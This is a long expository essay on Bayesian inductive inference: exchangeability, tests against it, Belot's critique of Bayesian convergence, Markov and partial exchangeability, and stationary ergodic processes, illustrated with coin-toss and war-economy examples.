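Suppose the first 20 tosses land HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. Schwarz thinks the next toss is more likely to be heads, and most people would agree. The sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also has ten heads and ten tails, but it gives no reason to favour heads. An agent with exchangeable beliefs must make the same forecast after both sequences. For the uniform observer, that forecast is 11/22, or 1/2.

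A small change to the prior gives the answer most people want. Let the observer keep 99% credence in the uniform mixture of coins and give the remaining 1% to the exact sequence that starts with heads and alternates forever. The alternating hypothesis gives the 20 observed tosses probability 1. The uniform mixture gives them probability

$$\frac{1}{21\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{1}{21\times 184{,}756} = \frac{1}{3{,}879{,}876}.$$

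The posterior odds in favour of alternation are therefore 3,879,876/99, or about 39,000 to 1, and the observer is nearly certain of heads. Alternation becomes the more probable hypothesis after only six tosses. Even with a prior credence of one in a million, it would have become more probable by the twentieth.

Replacing the uniform prior with another exchangeable one would not help much. The 20 alternating tosses have probability at most $(1/2)^{20}$ under any coin bias, and therefore under any mixture of biases. An observer who began with 1% credence in alternation would favour it by at least 10,000 to 1 after these tosses, however the other 99% was spread over the possible biases.

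The amended credences are not exchangeable, because they make the alternating string about 39,000 times as probable as any other arrangement of its ten heads and ten tails. An observer with exchangeable credences could not have given the alternating hypothesis positive probability. Exchangeability gives an infinite sequence the same probability as every sequence obtained by permuting finitely many of its tosses. A sequence that contains both heads and tails has infinitely many such rearrangements, so if its probability were positive, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. All heads and all tails are therefore the only exact infinite sequences to which such an observer can give positive probability.

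Schwarz thinks a reasonable credence function should be a mixture of possibilities, such as a stable chance process, a deterministic pattern, and a process in which each outcome depends on the previous one (which Markov exchangeability can handle). Such a mixture generally has no useful symmetry. To repair this when outcomes don't depend on earlier ones, he proposes choosing a finite class $D$ of simple patterns and applying de Finetti's theorem to the agent's credences conditional on the sequence not being in $D$.

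Schwarz hesitates to call these conditional credences exchangeable, since they exclude the patterned sequences but keep their disordered permutations. He also points out that the excluded sequences already had probability zero under the chance hypotheses. Removing them therefore leaves a mixture of independent tosses, which is always exchangeable. So the agent's credences are exchangeable conditional on there being no simple pattern, though not overall.

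The repair has little downside for the agent. If the sequence is not in $D$, it departs from every pattern in $D$ after some finite number of tosses, and from then on the agent forecasts exactly as an exchangeable observer would. If the sequence is in $D$, the agent soon becomes nearly certain of the right pattern. Schwarz suspects that $D$ need not be finite, provided that complicated patterns get much less credence than simple ones, which leads towards priors weighted by simplicity. A finite list still includes only the patterns its author thought of, and a list of deterministic patterns would not include the improving footballer.

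### Noticing the failure from outside

An agent whose credences are exchangeable cannot discover from the tosses that exchangeability was a mistake. If two strings share the same first $n$ tosses and continue with different orderings of the same later outcomes, they are permutations of each other, so the agent gives them the same probability. Conditioning on the first $n$ tosses divides both probabilities by the same number, which leaves them equal. The agent's credences about the remaining tosses are therefore still exchangeable, whatever the first $n$ outcomes were.

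After 20 alternating tosses, the uniform observer gives a probability of about one in 1.5 million that the next 20 will continue the alternation. The observer gives the same probability to every other arrangement of ten heads and ten tails, and so would find continued alternation no odder than any of them.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) shows how another person watching the tosses could bet against exchangeability, starting with a bettor who suspects that the tosses alternate. After each toss, the bettor divides the probability of the observed tosses under the alternating hypothesis by their probability under the coin that fits them best. If the tosses alternate, this ratio is $2^t$ after any even number $t$ of tosses. It first exceeds 100 at the seventh toss and is over a million by the twentieth.

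If the tosses come from some coin, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the true coin were in the denominator, the ratio would be the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by $c$ (Ville's inequality). The best-fitting coin gives the data at least as much probability as the true coin does, so the bettor's ratio never exceeds the gambler's capital. Because every exchangeable probability function is a mixture of coins, the same bound holds for all of them. It holds even if the bettor checks the ratio after every toss and stops at any time.

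A bettor who has no pattern in mind can put an average over many hypotheses in the numerator. Ramdas and colleagues average over all processes in which the chance of heads depends only on the previous toss. On the alternating sequence, the ratio passes 100 at the twelfth toss instead of the seventh because the bettor did not know the pattern. The test eventually detects every non-exchangeable process of this kind, except those that can get stuck on one outcome forever.

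A test that looks back only one toss fails on the sequence 00110011… Both 0 and 1 are followed by 0 and 1 equally often, so the sequence resembles tosses of a fair coin, and the ratio falls to zero. A bettor who looks back two tosses would detect the pattern, and one can combine tests that look back one toss, two tosses, three tosses and so on. But no test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If the first toss uses one coin and all later tosses use another with a different bias, the sequence is not exchangeable, but the only evidence of this will ever be a single toss.

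*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews tests that Vovk and others built from machine-learning algorithms for data more complicated than coin tosses. After each observation, the algorithm scores how strange every observation so far looks compared with the rest. The tester records the fraction that look stranger than the newest one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the newest observation is equally likely to have any rank, and the fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the tester bets against the fractions having this distribution.

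A bet on the next toss that is fair for every possible coin must pay the same for heads as for tails, so the bettor can never win anything. Vovk's tester avoids this problem by betting on ranks instead of the data, which discards some information, and by adding a little randomness. Ramdas and colleagues avoid it by using a ratio that stays below the capital from fair bets but isn't itself the capital from any such bets.

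Vovk describes a test on the USPS dataset of 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The test counted an image as strange if it was closer to a digit with a different label than to one with the same label. Starting from 1, the tester's capital grew to $4.71\times10^{18}$, so the order of the images clearly mattered. When the same images were in random order, the capital fell to 0.0142. Vovk suggests using such tests to decide when to retrain a classifier. For these digits, that would have been after about 2,400 images.

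As the loss on the shuffled digits suggests, a tester who bets against exchangeable data for a long time loses most of the capital. If the process then changes, the tester has to win it back before raising an alarm. From 0.0142, the capital would need to grow about 7,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk therefore also considers procedures that in effect keep starting new bets. They react faster to late changes but give a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 100, they guarantee only that the average wait for a first false alarm is at least 100 observations.

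The form of the bets also affects what they can detect. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, notes that the Simple Jumper, a popular version that needs little computation, detects only shifts in the average of the recorded fractions. If the fractions cluster at both ends of the interval, their average can remain 1/2, and the Simple Jumper's bets gain nothing. His own versions also bet on the spread and other features of the distribution.

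If one of these tests raises no alarm, we can conclude only that the failures it tests for have not shown up clearly. An agent who shares the bettor's suspicion can also give the hypothesis in the numerator some prior weight, as the observer with 1% credence in alternation did, but such an agent was never certain of exchangeability.

### Certainty of one's own success

Before the first toss, the uniform observer is certain that the frequency of heads will converge and that the forecasts will follow it. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that this kind of certainty is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality.

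In one of Belot's examples, a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the average forecast should approach the actual frequency of snow both on days when the forecast is at least 1/2 and on days when it is lower. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain they will be calibrated. Belot observes that any of them will be miscalibrated if it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. If the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, this produces the alternating sequence again (dry, snow, dry, snow and so on), with a forecast of 1/2 on every dry day and a lower one on every snowy day.

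Belot's main argument concerns an agent who sees an infinite sequence one toss at a time and must judge whether it is, say, eventually constant. No finite amount of data settles this. Suppose the agent is *open-minded*, meaning that after any data, some continuation would raise the agent's credence in "eventually constant" to 1/2 or more, and another would lower it below 1/2. An adversary can show heads until the credence reaches 1/2, then irregular tosses until it drops, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is not eventually constant, but the agent's credence never settles on either side of 1/2.

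Belot calls the set of sequences on which an agent fails to settle on the right answer the agent's *failure set*. For this question, every prior has an infinite failure set, and every agent gives their own failure set probability zero. An open-minded agent's failure set is also topologically large, because the sequences on which the agent succeeds form a *meagre*, or topologically negligible, set. Meagreness can be defined by a game in which two players take turns adding a finite block of tosses to a sequence. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player can always keep the final sequence out of it. Here the second player can do this by adding a block on each turn that makes the agent change sides, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

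Belot concedes that non-Bayesian methods do no better on this problem. He objects that a Bayesian who chooses a prior has to be certain of success, whereas users of other methods can admit they might fail. He also denies that the failure set contains only far-fetched sceptical scenarios, because the agent in his example eventually sees every toss.

Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that nobody can be open-minded about every question of this kind, because that would require giving positive probability to every individual sequence, and there are too many of them. Being open-minded about one set of sequences therefore requires being closed-minded about others, which can be reasonable. For example, an agent who is sure that the tosses come from a coin with a fixed bias may, after seeing one head and one tail, rule out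 that the sequence is eventually constant.

He also denies that topological size should constrain credence, and the game supports him. The second player can keep the frequency of heads from converging by adding ever longer blocks of heads and tails, so the set of sequences with a convergent frequency is meagre. Yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1, and few people would call it arrogant to expect that.

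Huttegger's main point is that agents observe only finitely many tosses. If an agent gives positive probability to every finite string, any finite run of data is compatible with both sequences on which the agent succeeds and sequences on which it fails. He proposes a framework of Andrey Kolmogorov's that treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. The set of sequences on which the agent fails is then identical to the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions.

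Huttegger anticipates the complaint that this sweeps the failure set "deeper under the carpet", and answers that the framework ignores only distinctions that no one could draw from a finite observation. But he acknowledges that which events count as the same depends on the agent's own prior, and Belot objected to the agent giving the failure set probability zero in the first place.

Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) offers Bayesians a different reply to Belot's argument. The convergence theorems behind that argument assume countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who require this only of finite lists can doubt that they will converge. Ruobin Gong and colleagues object that the "modest" credences proposed in this way are hardly modest, since they can converge to certainty in a false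 hypothesis.

Huttegger's appeal to finite data is persuasive for questions such as whether a sequence is eventually constant, since no decision has to wait for infinitely many tosses. It helps less with the snow forecasts, where anyone who gave alternation a little credence can see the failure within 20 days. A forecaster who gave it none will go on expecting, each day, to be calibrated from the next day onward.

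## Partial and Markov exchangeability

In his early work on inductive logic, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated exchangeability as a requirement of rationality for anyone with no evidence about the order of the outcomes. De Finetti considered it a personal judgement, which requires some knowledge of the situation. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, explains that de Finetti's view lets agents adopt a different symmetry when exchangeability seems inappropriate.

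Suppose an agent watches tosses of two coins, A and B, and knows which coin produced each toss. The order of each coin's tosses seems irrelevant to the agent, but swapping a toss of A with a toss of B could matter because the coins may have different biases. A sequence is *partially exchangeable* if its probabilities do not change when outcomes of the same kind, here tosses of the same coin, are swapped. Huttegger's other example is a medical trial in which the agent finds the results exchangeable among men and among women, but not between men and women.

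If both coins could go on producing tosses forever, a version of de Finetti's theorem holds. A particular record with $k_A$ heads in $n_A$ tosses of A and $k_B$ heads in $n_B$ tosses of B has probability

$$\int\!\!\int \theta_A^{k_A}(1-\theta_A)^{n_A-k_A}\,\theta_B^{k_B}(1-\theta_B)^{n_B-k_B}\,d\mu(\theta_A,\theta_B),$$

where $\mu$ is a joint prior over the two biases.

The symmetry still simplifies the agent's beliefs. Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, shows that the probabilities of the possible head counts determine the probability of every sequence of tosses. With ten tosses of each coin there are 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of counts, and because their probabilities sum to 1, 120 numbers are enough. Full exchangeability would reduce this to 20, while arbitrary beliefs about the 20 tosses would require 1,048,575.

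### What one coin reveals about another

Given the two biases, all the tosses are independent, so tosses of A are evidence about B only if the joint prior connects the biases. After one toss of A lands heads, the probability of heads on B is

$$\frac{E[\theta_A\theta_B]}{E[\theta_A]} = E[\theta_B]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)}{E[\theta_A]}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a single coin, with the covariance of the two biases in place of the variance of one bias. The table gives the forecast for B's first toss under four joint priors. In all four, each bias has a uniform marginal prior.

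| Joint prior | After 1 head in 1 toss of A | After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses of A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent biases | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Equal biases with probability 1/2, otherwise independent | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| Equal biases | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Opposite biases ($\theta_B=1-\theta_A$) | 0.333 | 0.300 |

If an agent is certain that the two coins have equal biases, it pools all the tosses, and its beliefs are fully exchangeable. An agent with independent priors learns about each coin separately. If the agent thinks the biases are opposite, heads on A is evidence against heads on B. This kind of negative correlation is possible between outcomes of different kinds, but not between outcomes in an infinite exchangeable sequence.

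The agent who gives equal biases a probability of 1/2 cannot find out from A alone whether the coins are alike. If A's bias is 0.7, this agent's forecast for B stays near 0.6 even after a million tosses of A. Tosses of B are much more informative. Suppose A has landed heads 700 times in 1,000, and B then lands heads three times in ten. The probability that the coins have equal biases falls from 50% to about 9%, and the forecast for B falls to 0.37. Someone who ignored A would forecast 0.33.

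Huttegger describes this kind of analogy as short-lived, because B's own record soon outweighs what the agent inferred from A. But an agent who was certain that the biases were equal still forecasts 0.70 for B after the same tosses. If the true biases are 0.7 and 0.3 and both coins are tossed equally often, that agent's pooled forecast approaches 0.5, and the error of about 0.2 for each coin never goes away.

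A prior concentrated near the line $\theta_A=\theta_B$ avoids this certainty but still lets the agent learn quickly about one coin from the other. De Finetti studied such cases as *approximate exchangeability*. *Approximate exchangeability and de Finetti priors in 2022* (Diaconis, 2023) reviews this work.

### Markov exchangeability

According to Di Cecco, de Finetti also suggested sorting observations by the outcome just before them. Tosses that follow heads then form one kind and tosses that follow tails form another, as if each kind had its own coin. If each coin has a fixed bias, the process is a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of the next outcome depends only on the present *state* (here, the latest outcome). A *transition matrix* lists these chances, with one row for each state. Someone who is unsure of the matrix can learn about it from the tosses, but the person who is certain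 that every toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 already believes in one particular Markov chain and has nothing to learn.

The corresponding symmetry is *Markov exchangeability*. An agent's credences are Markov exchangeable if any two strings with the same first state and the same number of transitions between each pair of states are equally probable. For example, HHTHT and HTHHT both start with H and contain one transition from H to H, two from H to T and one from T to H, so they must have the same probability. HHHTT also has three heads, but its transitions are different, so its probability may differ.

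Strings with the same first outcome and transition counts also have the same number of heads, so every exchangeable credence function is Markov exchangeable. The converse fails, so Markov exchangeability is the weaker condition. For 20 tosses, there are 382 possible combinations of first outcome and transition counts, so specifying a Markov exchangeable credence function takes 381 numbers, compared with 20 under full exchangeability.

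Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* that a recurrent process is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is Markov exchangeable. They called Markov exchangeability "partial exchangeability", a term we use here only for de Finetti's condition. A process is *recurrent* if, with probability one, it returns to its starting state infinitely often. If it is also Markov exchangeable, it returns infinitely often to every other state it visits.

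If the process starts in state $x_0$, and $t_{ij}$ is the number of transitions from $i$ to $j$, the representation is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int \prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,t_{ij}}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $p$ ranges over possible transition matrices and $\mu$ is the mixing measure. Any such mixture is Markov exchangeable, because the integral depends on the string only through its transition counts.

*Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Fortini and Petrone, 2014) outlines a proof of the converse that reduces the problem to ordinary exchangeability. The proof cuts the sequence into blocks just before each return to the starting state, so HTHTTH becomes HT, HTT and the beginning of a new block. Swapping the two complete blocks gives HTTHTH, which has the same transitions, so Markov exchangeability makes the blocks exchangeable. Recurrence guarantees an infinite supply of blocks,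 so by de Finetti's theorem they are a mixture of independent, identically distributed blocks. A Markov exchangeable process with independent, identically distributed blocks is a Markov chain, so the whole process is a mixture of Markov chains.

### When states stop recurring

Without recurrence the supply of blocks can run out, and the theorem can fail. Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, give an example with three states. The process starts in state 0 and follows one of two routes, each with probability 1/2:

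- 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, …
- 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, …

The routes have the same transition counts and the same probability, and the process is Markov exchangeable. But it cannot be a mixture of Markov chains. In a mixture, the probability of beginning 0, 0 would be the average of $p_{00}$, and the probability of beginning 0, 0, 0 would be the average of $p_{00}^2$. The first average is 1/2, so $p_{00}$ would sometimes be positive, and the second average would be positive too. But the probability of beginning 0, 0, 0 is zero, because neither route begins that way.

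The agent in this example knows that the process will visit state 0 exactly three times and move once to each of the three states. The representation fails for the same reason it fails for the urn with one red and one black ball. In *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, Zaman (1984) develops an urn interpretation of Markov exchangeable processes.

Zaman also found an approximate version of the theorem for finite sequences that are Markov exchangeable and stationary (with probabilities that do not depend on when observation begins). *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability* (1986) shows that shorter stretches of such a sequence are nearly mixtures of Markov chains. Von Rohrscheidt (2017) notes in *Bayesian Inference for Stationary Data on Finite State Spaces* that stationarity guarantees recurrence for infinite sequences.

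De Finetti's own definition rules out the three-state example. It uses a list of successors for each state, the outcomes that come immediately after the first visit, the second visit and so on. In HHTHTTH, the successors of H are H, T, T and those of T are H, T, H. De Finetti required that swapping finitely many entries within a list never change the probabilities, so each state's list is exchangeable. He conjectured in 1959 that, for recurrent processes, this symmetry characterises mixtures of Markov chains, and Fortini and colleagues proved it.

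They also proved that a process satisfies de Finetti's condition if and only if it is both Markov exchangeable and recurrent, so his condition is generally stronger than Markov exchangeability alone. To see why it implies recurrence, suppose that the process has a positive probability of visiting its starting state only finitely often, and write "none" in that state's list of successors for each visit that never happens. Some entry would then have a positive probability of being "none". The condition makes the entries exchangeable, so the first entry would have the same probability of being "none". But the first entry is never "none", because the process always has a next state.

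In the three-state example, the successors of state 0 can be 1, 0, 2 in that order, but never 1, 2, 0. De Finetti's condition would make the two orders equally probable. Di Cecco points out that the two definitions differ for finite sequences, because the lists of successors have only finitely many entries and recurrence no longer makes sense.

### The alternating sequence

An agent whose credences are a recurrent mixture of Markov chains expects to learn the transition matrix. Fortini and Petrone prove that, with probability one under the agent's own credences, its forecasts after successive visits to a state converge to that state's true transition chances. With finitely many states, the agent therefore expects its forecasts to merge with those of someone who knows the matrix. How fast the agent learns depends on the number of visits to each state, which may be far smaller than the length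 of the sequence.

Fortini and Petrone also show that if the rows of the matrix are independent in the prior, the forecast depends only on the current state and past transitions from it. For coin tosses with a uniform prior on each row, the agent applies Laplace's rule separately to tosses that follow heads and tosses that follow tails.

Take the sequence HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT, for which the uniform observer with fully exchangeable credences forecasts 1/2. Its 20 tosses contain 19 transitions, ten from H to T and nine from T to H. The latest toss is T, and all nine earlier tails led to heads, so the Markov exchangeable agent's probability of heads on the next toss is

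$$\frac{9+1}{9+2}=\frac{10}{11}\approx 0.91.$$

This agent gives a probability of about 0.26 that the next 20 tosses will continue the alternation, compared with about one in 1.5 million for the uniform observer.

The disordered sequence from the previous section, THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT, also ends in T. Six of the nine earlier tails were followed by heads, so the Markov exchangeable agent forecasts heads with probability 7/11, or 0.64. If the tosses came from an ordinary fair coin, this forecast would be wrong because the agent treated chance differences between the two rows as real.

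An agent who is unsure whether the previous toss matters can divide credence between the two models. Schwarz notes that a smooth prior over transition matrices gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the tosses are independent, so the agent has to give that hypothesis its own share of credence. Suppose the agent starts with equal credence in the uniform mixture of coins and the uniform mixture of Markov chains, and in the Markov case gives the first toss an even chance of heads. The alternating sequence has probability 1/220 under the mixture of chains and 1/3,879,876 under the mixture of coins, so the agent then favours the chains by about 17,600 to 1. The disordered sequence has almost exactly the same probability under both, so the agent remains undecided.

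These divided credences are still Markov exchangeable, since both parts are. The agent could also add some credence in strict alternation and keep Markov exchangeability, because strict alternation is a Markov chain with both chances of switching equal to 1. But the repeating pattern HHTHHT… is not a Markov chain of this kind, because heads is sometimes followed by heads and sometimes by tails, and predicting which requires knowing the last two tosses.

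### The price of a longer memory

To learn such patterns, the agent can let the chance of the next toss depend on the last $m$ tosses, called its *context*. The symmetry then requires two strings to have equal probability if they begin with the same $m$ outcomes and each outcome follows each context the same number of times in both. *Nonparametric Bayesian assessment of the order of dependence for binary sequences* (2004) calls this "partial exchangeability of order k", where $k$ is the memory length $m$, and uses the representation as a mixture of Markov chains to infer how long a memory the data support.

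With two outcomes there are $2^m$ contexts, each with its own unknown chance of heads. If the priors for these chances are independent, the agent learns about a context only when it occurs. About 100 occurrences reduce the posterior standard deviation of a chance near 1/2 to 0.05. For a fair coin, every context is equally common in the long run, so an average of 100 occurrences per context takes about $100\times 2^m$ tosses.

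The sceptic and the optimist from the first section show the effect on a credal interval. Suppose each applies their original prior separately to every context. After $n_c$ visits to the current context, their forecasts differ by $7/(n_c+9)$. The last column of the table gives this difference for a context with the average number of visits in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the difference is 0.78 for every length of memory.

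| Memory $m$ | Unknown chances | Tosses for an average of 100 visits per context | Interval width after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,200 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.70 |

With a memory of one toss, the agent needs about twice as much data as someone who treats the tosses as exchangeable. With a memory of ten, each context occurs less than once on average in 1,000 tosses, and the interval has hardly narrowed. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary partial exchangeability. A doctor who sorts patients by ten yes-or-no characteristics has 1,024 groups, most of which may contain nobody from the trial.

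Fair coins are a favourable case, because no context is especially rare. If a coin lands heads with chance 0.9, the chance that ten given tosses all land tails is one in ten billion, so seeing that context 100 times would take about a trillion tosses. Bad forecasts in such rare contexts matter little on average, unless the stakes are highest there.

A long memory slows learning much less when the data follow a simple pattern. In the 20 alternating tosses, an agent with a memory of ten has seen the current context HTHTHTHTHT five times before, with heads after it each time, so it forecasts heads with probability 6/7. The sequence uses only two of the 1,024 contexts, so the agent doesn't need to learn the chance of heads in the other 1,022 unless the pattern breaks. If it breaks, the agent enters a context it has never seen and forecasts heads with probability 1/2 again.

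The agent can learn from less data by giving up independent priors. As with coins A and B, a joint prior that makes similar contexts likely to have similar chances lets the agent use observations in one context to forecast in another. Fortini and Petrone construct priors of this kind from random walks on a coloured graph, where taking one transition can raise the probability of others with the same colour. Such a prior speeds up learning if the contexts are alike, but if they are not, the agent needs extra observations to overcome it.

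An agent can also spread its credence over several lengths of memory, so that its forecasts depend mostly on short memories until the data favour a longer one. If the longest memory with positive credence has length ten, the agent's overall credences keep the symmetry for $m=10$. If there is no upper limit, the symmetry may not hold for any fixed $m$, so the agent has to rely on a still weaker symmetry such as stationarity.

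## Stationarity and learning from one long run

An agent who puts no upper limit on the length of memory can still judge that the date at which observation begins makes no difference. The agent's credences are then *stationary*: for every string of outcomes $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and every delay $m$,

$$P(x_1=a_1,\dots,x_k=a_k)=P(x_{m+1}=a_1,\dots,x_{m+k}=a_k).$$

A delay of one step is enough to check. Von Rohrscheidt writes the condition as a symmetry between the two ends of a string,

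$$\sum_j P(j,a_1,\dots,a_k)=\sum_j P(a_1,\dots,a_k,j),$$

where $j$ runs over the possible outcomes. If the credences are exchangeable, each term on the left equals the matching term on the right, because moving the first outcome to the end is a permutation. Every exchangeable sequence is therefore stationary.

Stationary credences need not be exchangeable. Suppose an agent is certain that the tosses alternate and gives the first toss an even chance of heads. Whenever observation begins, HTHT… and THTH… each have probability 1/2, so the credences are stationary. But they are not exchangeable, because HTH has probability 1/2 and its rearrangement HHT has probability zero. According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary process is exchangeable if and only if its forecasts depend only on the frequencies of past outcomes, and not on their order.

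Al-Najjar and Shmaya think stationary beliefs suit an agent for whom the starting date is unremarkable and who watches the process without influencing it.

### Ergodic components

The ergodic theorem states that an agent with stationary credences is certain that every finite string of outcomes has a long-run frequency. The frequency of HH, for instance, is the limiting share of dates at which a head is followed by another head. These frequencies can differ from one run to another. A stationary process is *ergodic* if, with probability one, the long-run frequency of every string equals its probability. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) use this definition in *Predicting the outcomes of every process…*. Equivalently, a stationary process is ergodic if every event that is unaffected by shifting the starting date has probability 0 or 1. One such event is that the frequency of heads is above 0.6.

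Tosses of a coin with a known bias are ergodic. The uniform observer's tosses are not, because the first toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads but the long-run frequency of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Alternation with a random start is ergodic, because HTHT… and THTH… have the same long-run frequencies. The process is a mixture of those two sequences, but neither sequence is stationary on its own.

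By the *ergodic decomposition* theorem, every stationary probability function is a mixture of ergodic ones,

$$P(A)=\int Q(A)\,d\mu(Q),$$

with a unique mixing measure $\mu$ over the ergodic processes $Q$. If the agent's credences are exchangeable, $\mu$ puts all its weight on independent, identically distributed sequences, and the theorem reduces to de Finetti's. Without a further symmetry, the prior has to cover a vastly larger space. Von Rohrscheidt explains that an ergodic process may need a new table of chances for each length of memory, with no length at which the tables stop changing.

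An agent can learn from a single infinite run which component produced it. Suppose the agent is undecided between a fair coin and a Markov chain that repeats its previous outcome with probability 0.9. Heads have a long-run frequency of 1/2 under both, but HH has a frequency of 0.25 under the coin and 0.45 under the chain. The frequencies of all finite strings together specify an ergodic process, and with probability one that process is the one that generated the run.

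The run provides no information about frequencies in the other components. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, consider a process that produces either all zeros or all ones, each with probability 1/2. If the first outcome is 0, the agent becomes certain that every later outcome will be 0. The frequency of ones in this run is 0, although the agent initially assigned probability 1/2 to a one. Another agent, who initially assigned probability 1% to all ones, now has the same beliefs, and no later outcome can show which agent had the better prior.

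Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner doesn't need to settle this, because what matters is the future of the current run. They also show that frequencies need not take longer to learn under a mixture than under its components. If 1,000 observations bring the frequencies within a given margin of their long-run values with 95% probability under every component, the same holds for any mixture of the components.

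An agent with stationary credences also cannot think that wars will keep occurring forever but become so rare that their frequency falls to zero, because in an ergodic process, an outcome either has probability zero and never occurs, or has a positive long-run frequency.

### Forecasting as if one knew the component

The agent cannot forecast the next outcome directly from the frequencies. After $n$ outcomes, an insider, who knows the component, computes the probability of a given next outcome by dividing the probability of the observed string with that outcome added, which has length $n+1$, by the probability of the observed string. Al-Najjar and Shmaya point out that the agent has seen only one string of length $n$ and none of length $n+1$, so its estimates of both probabilities may be badly wrong.

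They prove that if an agent has stationary credences over finitely many outcomes, the agent's forecasts still weakly merge with those of an insider who knows the ergodic component, meaning that the two sets of forecasts become close except at increasingly rare dates. This holds for all components except a set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. The result covers processes whose forecasts depend on the whole past in complicated ways, such as noisy signals of a hidden state.

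The proof adds a third forecaster, the historian. Any stationary process can be extended infinitely far into the past, and the historian has seen all the outcomes from before the agent began, as well as everything since.

An observer forecasts a single fixed outcome after seeing the $n$ outcomes just before it. Let $h_n$ be the gap between this forecast and the historian's. By the martingale convergence theorem, $h_n$ tends to zero with probability one as $n$ grows.

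The agent's task is harder because the outcome to forecast changes at every date. The gap between agent and historian at date $n$ is $h_n$ calculated on a history shifted by $n$ steps, so by stationarity it has the same distribution as $h_n$. The probability of a gap larger than any given margin therefore tends to zero. But each date uses a different shifted history, so large gaps can keep occurring. Maker's generalisation of the ergodic theorem shows that the *average* of the shifted gaps still tends to zero with probability one.

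The historian can determine the component from the frequencies in the infinite past, so being told the component would not change the historian's forecasts. The same argument therefore applies to the insider, who knows the component but has seen only $n$ outcomes. The agent's and the insider's forecasts both approach the historian's on average, so they also approach each other.

### War and the economy

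Al-Najjar and Shmaya give an example in which the rare exceptions never stop. War occurs each year with probability 1/2. In peaceful years, the economy follows a fixed rule that assigns "bad" or "good" to the first year of peace since the last war, the second and so on. The agent does not know the rule and treats its entries as independent tosses of a fair coin. Each possible rule gives one ergodic component.

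Suppose the longest peace so far lasted 12 years and the present one has just reached 12. If the peace continues, the economy will depend on the thirteenth entry of the rule, which nobody has observed. The agent's forecast for war, a bad economy and a good economy is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). An insider who knows that the thirteenth entry is "good" forecasts (1/2, 0, 1/2). The agent would give the same forecast if the record were 12,000 years, so the gap of 1/4 recurs each time a peace matches the record, and the forecasts do not merge.

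They do merge weakly, because records soon become very rare. The first ten-year peace takes 2,046 years to arrive on average, and the first twenty-year peace takes about 2.1 million. The longest peace in a million years is typically about 19 years. By then the agent will have faced an unknown entry about 40 times. That is an average of twice per entry, because half the time war breaks out before the entry is revealed.

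The example also shows how a credal set can narrow and then widen again. Suppose the sceptic and the optimist from the first section treat the entries of the rule as tosses of a coin with unknown bias towards "good". After $k$ entries, their probabilities that the next entry is "good" differ by $7/(k+9)$, and their forecasts for a good economy in the coming year differ by half of that. Whenever the next entry is already known, they agree exactly. At a record peace in the millionth year, when they know only 19 entries, their interval for a good economy widens again to 0.125, compared with 0.39 before they knew any.

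### One predictor for every stationary process

In 1975, the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether a single forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, could learn the true probabilities of the next outcome for every stationary ergodic binary process. David Bailey proved in an unpublished thesis that no rule can do this with probability one (Morvai and Weiss 2007, *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series*). Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument in the late 1980s. Cover also asked whether a rule could learn the probabilities for one fixed outcome by using more and more of its past, which is an easier problem, and Donald Ornstein found a rule that can.

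The war example illustrates the idea behind the negative result. Just before an unknown entry, the true probability of a good economy is either 0 or 1/2, so any forecast is at least 1/4 away from one of the two. If fair coin tosses determine the entries, the record gives no information about the next one, so the forecaster has at least an even chance of being off by 1/4 or more at each new length of peace. With probability one, errors this large occur infinitely often, so every forecasting rule fails for almost every assignment of good and bad years.

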